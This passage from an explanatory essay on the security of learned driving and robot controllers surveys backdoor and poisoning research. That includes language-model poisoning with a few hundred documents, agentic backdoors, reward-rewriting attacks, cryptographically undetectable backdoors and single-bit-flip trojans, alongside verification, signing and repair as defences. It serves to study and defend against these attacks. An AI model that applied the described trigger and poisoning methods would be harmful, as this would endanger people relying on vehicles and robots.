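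Retraining on clean data didn't fully remove the effect. Gu and colleagues took a network with a similar backdoor, kept the layers that process the image and retrained the rest on Swedish signs. The new network classified 74.9 percent of ordinary signs correctly but only 61.6 percent of signs with the trigger, a yellow square. They also found three groups of neurons in the original network that responded only to the trigger, by comparing the network's activity with and without it. An owner who doesn't know the trigger can't make that comparison.

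Someone who inspected the training photos could have caught this attack, because a stop sign labelled as a speed limit is plainly wrong. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) describes an attack on imitation learning that needs no wrong labels. It adds a small red patch to some of the frames in which the demonstrator accelerates and leaves the recorded action unchanged. The network learns to associate the patch with accelerating. Altering 5 percent of the acceleration frames, or 2.31 percent of the whole dataset, was enough to make the network accelerate almost every time the patch appeared. When the patch was absent, its performance stayed close to that of a network trained on unaltered data.

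Tampered data is much harder for a reviewer to spot when its labels are correct. In recordings from customers' cars, the label is whatever the driver did, so a reviewer would have to notice that an odd object keeps appearing when drivers take the same action.

An attacker can also target the world model, the part of some driving systems that predicts how the scene will develop. *BadDreamer* (2026) describes poisoned training data that teaches a world model to erase a delivery rider in a yellow helmet from its predictions, so the path planner has no rider to avoid. The attack worked in 86.2 percent of cases, but a rider in blue also triggered it in 24.6 percent of cases, and a yellow bicycle in 31.4 percent. Testers might well notice such an imprecise backdoor just by driving past enough ordinary riders.

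Attackers also risk discovery if they poison too much of the data. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) tested poisoning rates from 10 to 40 percent in simulated driving and found that the network's ordinary driving got worse as the rate rose. *State Backdoor* (2026) reports that an attack on a robot controller succeeded over 90 percent of the time with 10 percent of the data poisoned, and that higher rates harmed the robot's normal work.

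### Whether 250 examples are enough

Research on language models has cast doubt on the assumption that an attacker must alter a fixed percentage of the training data. At a rate of 2.31 percent, the attacker would have to alter 23,100 clips in a training set of a million, and 2.31 million in a set of 100 million. The training data of a carmaker with a huge fleet would then be very hard to poison.

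Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. Adding 250 of these documents to the training data made models of every size produce gibberish after the trigger, but adding 100 did not. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of their training data.

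The pattern also held for fine-tuning, the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

The experiments don't establish that a few hundred clips would be enough to attack a driving network regardless of the size of the fleet. Producing gibberish is about the simplest behavior an attacker could want, and a trigger phrase is always the same string of characters, whereas an object in the street looks different depending on distance, angle and light. Souly and colleagues also measured the main attack right after the first stage of training and didn't test whether it would survive the later stages. In a related test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

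In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied agents, language models that run commands on a computer and so more closely resemble controllers. They poisoned 0.1 percent of the text in only the first stage of training. When the trigger was a type of file name that could occur in normal work, their largest agent, with 4 billion weights, produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 percent of prompts containing it. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the figure was 10.5 percent. Ordinary tests of the agent's ability showed no sign of either backdoor.

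The 0.1 percent of poisoned data in this study was 100 million tokens (pieces of words), about 240 times as much as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The attack still worked occasionally at 0.0005 percent, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount Souly and colleagues used. A small, fixed amount of poisoned data may therefore be enough to plant a complicated behavior weakly, but reliable control takes much more.

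Both results apply most directly to robots and cars that use a language model to interpret scenes, because that model may have learned from text on the public web. Neither study tested whether poisoned text could change how a machine moves. For networks that learn only from driving video, the figure of 250 is a reason to worry about the number of poisoned examples as well as their percentage of the training data, but it doesn't estimate how many an attack would need.

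### Control of the training process

An attacker who has broken into the training computer can do more than add examples. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, studied this for reinforcement learning. After each practice run in the simulator, their attack adds a trigger to a small share of the recorded observations and rewrites the rewards. At a step with the trigger, the new reward is

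r = 1 − γ × V if the network took the attacker's chosen action,

r = 0 − γ × V if it did anything else,

where V is the total reward the network can expect from the next situation onwards and γ is a discount on future rewards. Suppose γ is 1 and the attacker wants the car to accelerate towards a lorry. The crash makes V equal to −10, so the reward is 1 + 10 = 11, and the total is 11 − 10 = 1. If the car brakes instead, V is 5, the reward is −5 and the total is 0. The rewritten reward cancels all the consequences, so the network learns to accelerate whenever it detects the trigger. A second correction, to the step before, keeps its normal driving unaffected.

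When the trigger was present, the networks chose the attacker's action 100 percent of the time in six simulated tasks, including merging on a highway and racing a car. They still earned at least 96.5 percent of the usual reward without the trigger. The attack can leave evidence, since a reward of 11 would stand out if normal rewards were between −1 and 1. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that developers could look for such outliers, and they recommend isolating the computers used for training.

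*BadVLA* (2025) describes a backdoor that someone who controls the training can plant in robots that follow spoken or written instructions. When a red mug was in view, the simulated robot almost always failed at a task it otherwise did well. Mixing poisoned examples into the training data didn't work in the same tests, because the resulting robots failed at everything, with or without the trigger, and no owner would have accepted them. However, those examples paired the trigger with random movements. *State Backdoor* reports an attack success rate of over 90 percent, which suggests that better-designed poisoned examples can work.

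Making a robot fail is much easier than making it complete a different task. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to make a robot pick up and place a cup when it had been told to pick up a bowl. With 1 percent of the demonstrations poisoned, two earlier methods averaged 8 to 18 percent success, depending on the robot model. The new method averaged 78 percent, and the robots' success at ordinary tasks fell by only about 4 percentage points. They also hijacked a real robot in trials.

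The method requires access that someone who only contributes data doesn't have. It first adjusts the colour, size and position of the trigger object to suit the network. It then trains two sets of added weights, one on clean examples and one on poisoned examples. Training them separately keeps the more numerous clean examples from overwriting what the network learns from the poisoned ones. Finally, it merges both sets into one ordinary-looking network.

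*AttackVLA* (2025), which also tested such hijacking on physical robots, argues that backdoors are better suited to hijacking than adversarial examples. An adversarial example has to alter the network's output at every step, whereas a backdoor can build a whole new sequence of movements into the network.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Ordinary accuracy tests missed all these backdoors, but a more sophisticated test might have exposed them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some networks can contain backdoors that no practical test can detect.

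In their setting, a customer pays an untrusted company to train a classifier that answers yes or no. The company delivers a classifier h and secretly keeps a key. With the key, it can take any input x and make a small change to get x′, for which

h(x′) = −h(x),

where 1 means yes and −1 means no. "Undetectable" means that no efficient test can distinguish classifiers made in this way from honestly trained ones noticeably better than by guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Testers with unlimited time are outside the theorem.

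The first result concerns black-box tests, in which the customer can submit inputs and see the answers but can't inspect the classifier itself. The company uses a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a private key can produce for a given message but anyone can check with a public key. It treats one part of every input as a message and another part, such as the last digits of some numbers, as a possible signature. A small network beside the original classifier checks the signature and reverses the answer if the signature is valid.

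An input almost never contains a valid signature by chance, and the customer can't forge one, so the customer can't find any input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. Seeing some of the company's triggered inputs doesn't help the customer make new ones. The construction works for any classifier. It assumes only that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, as most of modern cryptography does. However, it doesn't hide the signature checker from someone who examines the network itself.

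The second result covers white-box tests, in which the customer has the weights, the design and the training data. It applies to a much simpler kind of network:

h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ × cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

The numbers gᵢ and bᵢ are random, and training sets only the weights wᵢ. The dishonest company uses the right data and the right training method. It tampers only with the random numbers, choosing values of gᵢ that look random but contain a hidden pattern. Adding the key to x then shifts the input of every cosine by about half a cycle, and

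cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt).

Every term changes sign, so a sum of 0.8 becomes about −0.8 and the answer flips. To detect the pattern, a tester would have to solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Encryption meant to resist quantum computers relies on the difficulty of such problems. A similar construction, for networks with one layer of the max(0, W × x + b) kind, relies on the difficulty of finding a faint pattern in noisy data. A fast method for solving these problems would remove the guarantees. This type of backdoor is also easy to steal, because anyone who compares one triggered input with its original can recover the key.

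The theorem implies that even if a training method produced networks with no adversarial examples, a dishonest trainer could deliver a network with an adversarial example next to every input, and no efficient test could distinguish it from an honestly trained one.

The results of Goldwasser and colleagues apply less broadly to driving than their paper's title suggests. The white-box proof covers small networks whose first layer stays random, while training adjusts every layer of a driving network. They also leave open whether their white-box backdoors would survive further training. The signature backdoor applies to large networks too, but it depends on exact digits in the input. Someone with a printed sign can't control the last digit of each pixel's value, because camera noise and changing light would alter it. Error-correcting codes could make the backdoor tolerate some noise. An intruder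 who can change the camera images inside the car could trigger the backdoor more easily, but may not need one.

A customer could supply the random numbers for training and demand a mathematical proof that the company followed the agreed training method. That would stop the white-box attack when the company provides only computing power, but this is much harder to arrange when the company also designs the network.

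*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that attackers who can only poison data have less power. To acquire the backdoor, the network has to learn the rule that separates triggers from other inputs, using only the attacker's labelled examples. A defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn this way, the attacker can't plant the backdoor either. In Kaneko's tests on four language models, the attacker and the defender both succeeded with an easy secret rule and both failed with a hard one.

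This result is about reconstructing a trigger, not detecting whether one exists. Before an attack, the defender normally has no examples of the trigger. The proof also covers only attacks that work through labels, so it doesn't apply directly to the red patch, where the labels were correct.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Someone might neutralise a backdoor that nobody can detect, just as a doctor can wash her hands without knowing whether there are germs on them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) takes this comparison from Or Zamir, who helped prove the 2022 theorem.

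The simplest example is a program that adds numbers on a clock face with n hours but gets a random 15 percent of sums wrong. To find x + y without requesting that sum directly, a second program picks a random number u, uses the first program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it again to add the two results, which cancels out u. All three results are right with probability 0.85³, or about 61 percent. If the second program repeats this 101 times with new values of u and takes the majority answer, it is wrong about 1 percent of the time or less. An attacker who knows one particular sum that the first program gets wrong gains almost nothing, because the second program hardly ever requests it.

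Goldwasser and colleagues prove that similar methods work for several kinds of prediction task, without access to the weights. The defender need not assume anything about the suspicious network, but must know something about the right answers, for example that they are close to a linear function or a polynomial of the inputs. For driving, the defender would need a rule that links the correct steering in one scene to the correct steering in other, randomly chosen scenes. No such rule is obvious for camera images, so the methods are promising in principle but cannot yet be used in a car.

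A more practical method discussed in the 2022 paper is to add random noise to an input several times and average the network's answers. This removes a backdoor if the attacker's change to the input is small compared with the noise. But a dishonest trainer who expects the noise can design a trigger that still works, or corrupt the network's answers for all inputs near a chosen one.

### Signed files and secure boot

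Once training is over, the carmaker has a file of weights, and detecting changes to a finished file is a problem that cryptographers have largely solved. The carmaker computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents, and signs it with a private key. The car stores the matching public key and accepts the file only if

Verify(public key, hash(file), signature) = true.

Changing one of a network's billion weights gives the file a completely different hash, and an attacker without the private key can't produce a valid signature for it. Hashing and signing treat the file as a string of bits, so they protect a network just as well as a program.

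Secure boot applies the same check each time the computer starts. Permanent code in the chip verifies the first program before running it, that program verifies the next, and so on up to the operating system and the driving software. The carmaker has to include the network's weights in this chain, because otherwise an intruder could still replace the weights file on the disk. The car also has to refuse old versions with known flaws, since their signatures remain valid. Someone who steals the private key can sign any file so that it passes the signature check.

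A valid signature is evidence that the holder of the key approved this exact file, not that the network is safe. If poisoned clips or a dishonest supplier had already given the network a backdoor, the carmaker would sign it and every car would accept it.

The same limit applies to networks that developers download. Shamir suggested that an attacker could offer an altered face-recognition network on a mirror site or present it as an improved version. The alteration takes the 512 numbers the network uses to describe a face, rotates them until two people chosen by the attacker differ in only one number, and sets that number to zero. This is a single linear step, so it fits into the last layer. A developer can detect an altered copy by comparing its hash with the one the original publisher lists, but the publisher lists no hash for an "improved" version.

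### Bits that flip in memory

A signature check at start-up also misses changes that an attacker makes afterwards. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of memory so often that it disturbs the charge in a neighbouring row and changes a bit there from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The file on the disk does not change, so its signature remains valid.

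A single bit can matter because computers store numbers using an exponent, so 0.75 is stored as 1.5 × 2⁻¹. Changing one bit of the exponent turns this into 1.5 × 2⁰, or 1.5, and changing another turns it into 1.5 × 2¹²⁷, a number with 39 digits.

Earlier backdoors made by flipping bits needed tens or hundreds of flips, which is very hard to achieve. The backdoor in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) needed only one. The security site CISO2CISO quotes their results on four image collections, including one of German traffic signs. On average, the backdoor worked 99.6 percent of the time and lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.06 percent. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* also reports a method that needs only one bit.

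These attacks need a lot of access, because the attacker has to run a program on hardware that shares memory with the network. According to *Deep TROJ* (2024), the attacker must also know or work out the weights and know where they are in memory. ID Tech Wire's *OneFlip Attack Shows How a Single Bit Flip Can Backdoor AI* points to cloud computers shared by several customers, where such access is easier to get than in a car. Someone with that access in a car might send false steering commands instead of changing the weights, unless the carmaker has isolated the programs.

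*GPUHammer* (2025) describes the first successful Rowhammer attack on NVIDIA graphics processors with a common type of graphics memory. Graphics processors run most large networks, and their memory had seemed harder to attack because it responds more slowly and refreshes its charges more often. The attack reduced the accuracy of networks by up to 80 percent. This is sabotage rather than a backdoor, and an owner would probably notice it quickly. For example, a car controlled by the network might drive badly.

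Error-correcting memory repairs many single flipped bits, though not every computer has it. A driving network's weights don't change during a trip, so the car's software could periodically recompute their hash and stop the car safely if the hash had changed. It would also have to check the surrounding code. In *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) flipped a bit in the runtime's code instead of the weights and evaded all known defences, most of which examine only the network. A conventionally programmed controller is vulnerable to the same kind of attack because its instructions are also stored in memory.

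### Malicious code in ordinary software

Written code can also contain a backdoor before anyone signs it. Engineers can at least read the source code, but this doesn't always reveal what the computer will run.

A compiler translates source code into the instructions a computer runs. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a compiler that recognises the Unix login program and adds a secret password to it. The compiler also recognises its own source code and inserts both tricks into each new version of itself. The attacker can then delete every trace from the source, so an engineer could read every line of the login program and the compiler and find nothing wrong.

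To detect this attack, David A. Wheeler proposed compiling the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then using the result to compile the same source again. If the final output matches the suspect compiler bit for bit, the suspect compiler corresponds to its source, unless both compilers contain the same hidden malicious code.

In 2024, an attack on XZ Utils, a compression tool in most versions of Linux, came close to succeeding. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years gaining the maintainer's trust, then hid malicious code in files that looked like test data. The script that activated the code was in the release packages but not in the public source repository, where reviewers would normally look. On some systems, the code let the attacker take control of a computer remotely through the program that handles secure logins.

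Several Linux distributions signed the compromised version and sent it to users of their test releases. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor because logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. The backdoor obeyed only commands signed with the attacker's private key, so nobody could have found it by sending test commands. In this respect it resembled the black-box backdoor in the 2022 theorem, and finding either one meant inspecting the code or the model itself.

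Written code still has an advantage in source review, because a reviewer can reject code that is too obscure to understand. Rejecting weights for that reason would mean rejecting every large network. Wheeler's comparison is also less useful for networks, because a second training run usually ends with different weights unless developers reproduce every random number and the exact order of the calculations. Even a match would confirm only that the recorded data and random numbers produce this network. If the data contained poisoned clips, both runs would produce the same backdoor.

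The XZ case suggests that conventional software's advantage is greatest once someone suspects tampering. Reviewers had missed the malicious code for weeks, but after Freund reported it, engineers quickly identified and withdrew the affected versions, and researchers soon worked out how the backdoor operated. A carmaker that suspected a backdoor in its driving network could return to an earlier network or retrain on data it trusted, but without examples of the trigger, it might never find out whether the backdoor existed.

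## Whether flaws can be ruled out and repaired

A carmaker that cannot find a backdoor by testing could try to prove that its network never gives a dangerous output. Engineers have produced such proofs for some conventional programs. Researchers working on neural networks have practised mostly on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

### From a lookup table to 45 networks

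ACAS Xu tracks a nearby aircraft and advises its own aircraft to turn left or right, gently or sharply, or to do nothing. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues describe the original design in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*. Engineers computed the best advice in advance for a grid of 120 million situations and stored it in a table rather than a neural network.

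The table took up about 2 GB even after engineers thinned it out. Sheikhi and Bak explain in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (2023) that this may be too much for the certified computers on unmanned aircraft. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to imitate the table, and their weights together fit into 5 MB. Each network has 300 units and about 13,000 weights. It takes in the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores each of the five possible pieces of advice. The system switches between networks depending on its previous advice and on how soon the two aircraft will be at the same altitude.

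An engineer can check a table entry by entry, but a network accepts any combination of distances, angles and speeds, and there are far too many combinations to try. The engineers wanted guarantees, such as that the network advises a turn if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

### Proof by cases

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a program that could prove such properties for the ACAS Xu networks. It relies on the fact that a unit of the form max(0, …) is either off, with output 0, or on, in which case it passes its input through unchanged. Once each unit is fixed as on or off, the whole network is a linear formula, and standard methods can find its largest value exactly.

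Take a toy steering network with two units. Its input x is the car's distance to the right of the lane centre, between −1 and 1 metre, and its output y is how many degrees to steer left:

h₁ = max(0, x + 0.5)

h₂ = max(0, x − 0.5)

y = 4 × h₁ − 4 × h₂

Suppose engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 5. A quick estimate looks at each unit separately. The most h₁ can be is 1.5 and the least h₂ can be is 0, so y is at most 6. That isn't good enough, because it combines two values that never occur together. Splitting into cases gives the exact answer:

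| First unit | Second unit | Values of x | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | −1 to −0.5 | 0 |
| on | off | −0.5 to 0.5 | 4x + 2, so at most 4 |
| on | on | 0.5 to 1 | 4 |
| off | on | none | – |

The output never exceeds 4 degrees, which proves the property. If the limit had been 3 degrees, the second row would have contained counterexamples, such as x = 0.4, where the network steers 3.6 degrees.

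Every additional unit doubles the number of combinations. With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, so no computer could check them all. Reluplex avoids most of them by splitting a unit only when it has to. In the toy network, splitting the second unit is enough. If that unit is off, x is at most 0.5, so h₁ is at most 1 and y at most 4. If it is on, x is at least 0.5, so the first unit must be on too and y is exactly 4. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast on every network.

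The original checks on ACAS Xu took between seconds and days, and some never finished. Verifiers have since become much faster, and the organizers of the 2026 verification competition allowed a little under two minutes for each of the same 186 checks.

### One answer and a whole flight

A network can satisfy the property about turning and still cause a collision, because the property covers only one output at one moment. It doesn't specify whether the turn is early enough, or what the network will advise a second later, when both aircraft have moved. To prove a flight safe, engineers have to model how the aircraft move and check the whole loop of advice, movement and new advice.

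Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted this for the system's full range of speeds and directions. They made the task easy for the networks by assuming that the other aircraft flew straight at a constant speed, the sensors were perfect, and the system's own aircraft followed all advice immediately. They defined a collision as coming within 500 feet of the other aircraft with no vertical separation.

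They worked backwards from every kind of collision. They computed where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and ran the networks to see which of those positions would have produced the command that led to the later one. They repeated this until each path either had no possible earlier position or reached a legitimate starting point. They rounded positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks to keep the number of positions finite, and replayed any collision they found in this rounded system with the original networks.

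The search usually found a real collision in less than a minute. In one case, the system's own aircraft was already moving out of the path of a faster one behind it, and the network turned it back into that path. In another, the advice flipped from a gentle left turn to a sharp right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the other aircraft jumped from −180 to +180 degrees. Those two angles describe the same direction, but they are as far apart as possible as inputs to a network. A programmer could also mistakenly treat them as different directions in handwritten code.

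Bak and Tran didn't test the table that the networks imitate, so it is unclear how many of these collisions result from compressing the table into networks. Making the system act at a longer range or adding a "do not turn" option might prevent one of them, so the system's design may also be a cause.

They did prove the rounded system safe when its own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but few unmanned aircraft fly that fast. The proof took 32 minutes. They found another collision between 950 and 1,000 feet per second.

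Manzanas Lopez and colleagues had earlier proved, for the same networks, that ten encounters at equal altitude were safe. The two results are compatible because each of those proofs covers only a limited set of starting positions. The researchers also had the system act every two seconds instead of every second, so they analyzed a slightly different system.

Judged by random simulation alone, the networks would have looked nearly perfect. Bak and Tran found an average of about 17 collisions per 1.5 million simulated encounters at equal altitude, and roughly one per 21 million when altitude changed. Those odds may be reassuring if encounters happen by chance, but an attacker who flies the other aircraft can choose the encounter. Sheikhi and Bak let the other aircraft hold a constant turn instead of flying straight. When they varied both aircraft's speeds and the other aircraft's starting position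 and heading, collisions at equal altitude were at least fifty times as common with a turn, even though the other aircraft wasn't trying to hit anything. When they fixed some of those conditions, the increase was often much smaller, and some turns made collisions rarer.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94 percent of them, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. It starts with fast estimates that are much tighter than the one that gave 6 in the toy example but work in a similar way, and it splits a problem into cases when those estimates can't settle it. A deliberately basic tool settled 46 percent, so many of the problems are no longer hard.

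The largest network in the competition has 138 million weights. Companies seldom publish the size of their driving networks, but Figure's balance controller for humanoid robots has 10 million weights, and the smaller steering network that Chernikova and colleagues attacked has 25 million. So verifiers can at least load networks of a realistic size, but they prove only narrow claims about them. For example, some of the 18 properties for the largest network allow changes to only a single pixel.

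For image networks, the verifier usually proves that no change within a set limit alters the label of one particular photo, and the proof doesn't extend to other photos. The competition's traffic-sign problems cover three photos for each of three networks. A car that takes in 36 views a second would need a new proof for each view, and those proofs still wouldn't cover a sticker, which changes a few pixels by more than the limit allows.

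Developers can train networks so that proofs are easier to find, but this makes the networks less accurate. One network in the competition labels small photos correctly 84 percent of the time, and α,β-CROWN proved that 66 percent of its answers were correct and would stay correct if each value in the photo changed by up to 2/255 of the brightness range. For a similar network trained to withstand changes four times as large, the figures were 57 and 35 percent. A driving system that misread two out of five signs in good conditions would be unsafe, even if all its other readings could be proved correct.

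Proofs about the whole control loop have covered much smaller networks. In the yearly ARCH-COMP event, teams try to prove closed-loop properties of learned controllers for cars, aircraft and robots. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, write that no controller had more than a thousand units or more than 12 inputs. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, reused the 12 test problems from 2025.

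One of those problems involves a cruise control network with fewer than 2,000 weights. The tools have to prove that when a car about 80 to 100 metres ahead suddenly slows down, the controlled car keeps a safe distance for the next five seconds. Several tools proved this, the fastest in 0.6 seconds.

Proofs over longer periods are harder because the tools enclose all possible states in a region that is slightly too large, and the excess grows at every step. In a spacecraft docking problem with a 40-second horizon, simulations looked stable, but the region grew too large to be useful. The problem remained unsolved in 2025. But the tools were good at finding faults. In a simplified relative of ACAS Xu that advises climbing or descending, they proved five of eight scenarios unsafe. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a newer tool that solves more of the 2025 problems than earlier tools of its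 kind.

Stating what the network should do is another obstacle, and faster tools won't remove it. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists both scale and the limited range of properties that engineers can express as open problems. "Stay 500 feet away" is easy to write in terms of positions, but for a network that takes in pixels, "don't hit a pedestrian" would require a mathematical definition of every image that contains a pedestrian.

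### Proofs that rounding can break

Verifiers usually reason about exact numbers, but computers round. In the common 32-bit format,

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0,

because the format can't distinguish 100,000,001 from 100,000,000. If the computer does the subtraction first, the answer is 1. Two programs that run the same network may add numbers in a different order and so get different outputs.

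The difference is usually tiny, but an attacker can look for places where it matters. Jia and Rinard, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), found adversarial examples for images on which a verifier had proved that none existed. Zombori and colleagues, in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), built networks with very large and very small weights, in which rounding hid a backdoor from the verifier. A dishonest supplier could in principle deliver such a network with a genuine-looking certificate. Zombori and colleagues also found that changing the weights very slightly before verifying is a simple defence.

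Rounding also affects the competition's results. Under its earlier rules, one tool's proof of a property and another tool's counterexample could both count as correct if the counterexample violated the property only within the permitted tolerance. Since 2026, a counterexample has to satisfy the limits exactly to overturn another tool's proof. But Ladner and colleagues concede that their reference program also rounds, so it can't settle the closest cases.

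Some tools account for rounding, including third-placed PyRAT when it runs on an ordinary processor. Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organizers scored as wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample, and a last-minute bug in one tool caused 955 such answers. The organizers want every tool to eventually output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check, which is already normal practice in the most demanding work on conventional code.

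### The standard for conventional code

The best-known example of that work is seL4, a kernel, which is the innermost part of an operating system. Its developers proved that its C code does exactly what a mathematical specification requires, which rules out many flaws, such as letting an overlong message overwrite memory. The kernel has under 10,000 lines of C, and verifying it took 20 person-years. At the same rate per line, verifying the 300,000 lines Tesla deleted would have taken at least 600 person-years.

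The seL4 proof assumes that the processor works as documented, and it doesn't cover some information leaks, such as those through timing. It also doesn't show that a machine running seL4 behaves safely. Proving one property of a controller doesn't prove that an aircraft will fly safely, whether the controller is learned or conventional code.

DARPA, the research agency of the US military, tested such proofs against real attackers. In its HACMS program, engineers rebuilt the software of an unmanned helicopter, Boeing's Little Bird, on top of seL4. They then gave professional hackers control of the part of the system that handled the camera. The hackers could crash that part but could not break out of it to interfere with the flight. This is strong evidence that software with such proofs can contain an intruder, although specialists had rebuilt this system at great expense. Very little of the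 code in cars on sale has had similar treatment.

Formal verification is quickly becoming less expensive. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases, Claude had to fix bugs in the code first. The properties are narrower than seL4's; for example, some of the proofs show that test programs built from a library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size. Anthropic sells Claude and has an interest in the result, but anyone can check the proofs by machine. People still have to judge whether the proved property is the one they need.

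AI also finds flaws in conventional code much faster than people did, which helps attackers as well as defenders. In the short run, this is bad for cars with a lot of old code and slow updates. In the longer run, each flaw found can be fixed for good, and a proof can rule out a whole class of flaws. If both trends continue, the security benefit of deleting 300,000 lines shrinks, because the owner could have them checked instead. However, a proof of memory safety would not have helped with Apollo's planner, which stops for boxes at the roadside as its engineers intended.

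AI also speeds up work on neural network verifiers. Vibecheck, which came second in VNN-COMP, settled 98 percent as many problems as the winner, and its two creators had Claude write it in two months. Verifiers are now easier to build, but they still lack a definition of a pedestrian and still face an exponential number of cases. Unless researchers find a way around those obstacles, easier proofs will improve the software around a driving network much more than the network itself.

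### Patching a controller

When verification fails, engineers need to repair the controller. For written code, they usually change a few lines and leave the rest alone. A similarly local fix for a network is to block the unsafe output, but this may come too late. If a car is approaching an obstacle too fast to stop, blocking its last command to accelerate won't prevent the crash, because the error occurred several seconds earlier.

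In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) repair a controller by searching backwards from a failure for the point at which a different action would still have helped. They train a controller that divides all situations into small cells and assigns one fixed action to each. When their method finds a possible collision, it looks for a safe alternative action in the cell where the failure occurred. If there is none, it goes back one step and tries again. It then changes the action in the necessary cells, leaves the others unchanged, and verifies the result.

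They compared this with other repairs on a cruise control task in which a car must not hit a slower one ahead. Some methods also received a list of all the situations in which a crash is already unavoidable:

| Repair | Given the list? | Proved safe afterwards? | Behavior changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local patches (Kresse and colleagues) | yes | yes | 8% |
| Retraining the same kind of controller | yes | yes | 97% |
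| Retraining an ordinary network | yes | yes | 48% |
| Local patches (Kresse and colleagues) | no | yes | 13% |
| Further training with safety rewards, ordinary network | no | no | 41% |

Retraining worked when it used the list, but it changed much more of the controller's behavior, and each change could introduce a new fault. The comparison with ordinary networks is imperfect because those networks were safer to begin with. Another method of patching an ordinary network changed only about 1 percent of its behavior, but the verifier couldn't process the patched network, so the network's safety is unknown.

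The patches improved the cruise controllers' performance as well as their safety. In a spacecraft docking task based on ARCH-COMP's, Kresse and colleagues got all three controllers to pass verification. For the least safe one, they changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total.

This is real progress on the complaint that engineers can't patch networks one flaw at a time, but it works only when there are few enough cells for patches to cover. Two numbers, distance and relative speed, describe the cruise controller's situation, so a hundred steps for each gives 10,000 cells. An image with 49,152 values and two brightness levels per value would have 2⁴⁹¹⁵² cells, and no patch could cover more than a negligible share of them. Bak and Tran's rounding has the same limitation, because both methods make a network verifiable by making it behave like a lookup table again.

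### Retraining and the Go programs

Retraining is the usual repair for networks that process images. The board game Go provides an unusually clean test of how well retraining works against an opponent who adapts.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary against KataGo, a program that plays better than any human, using an approach Gleave had earlier applied to simulated robots. The adversary won nearly all its games against KataGo, although amateurs could beat it easily. Its most successful trick was to get KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surround the ring. KataGo didn't respond until it was too late to save the ring. People learned the trick and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help.

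KataGo's developers added positions from the attack to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested that defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The second defence alternated between training new adversaries and retraining KataGo against them, and the third replaced the network with one of a different design. Some of the defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained adversaries won most of their games against all three. Some of these adversaries used variations on the ring.

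Go programs should be easy to defend because the rules are exact, the whole board is visible, and developers can run as many practice games as their computing budget allows. A carmaker that retrains its network on photos of stickered signs has none of these advantages. However, few attackers could practise against a car's network as often as a Go adversary does against its victim, unless they extracted the network first. Retraining is therefore worth doing against known attacks, but its success against them is poor evidence that it will stop new ones.

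### A simple monitor that can take over

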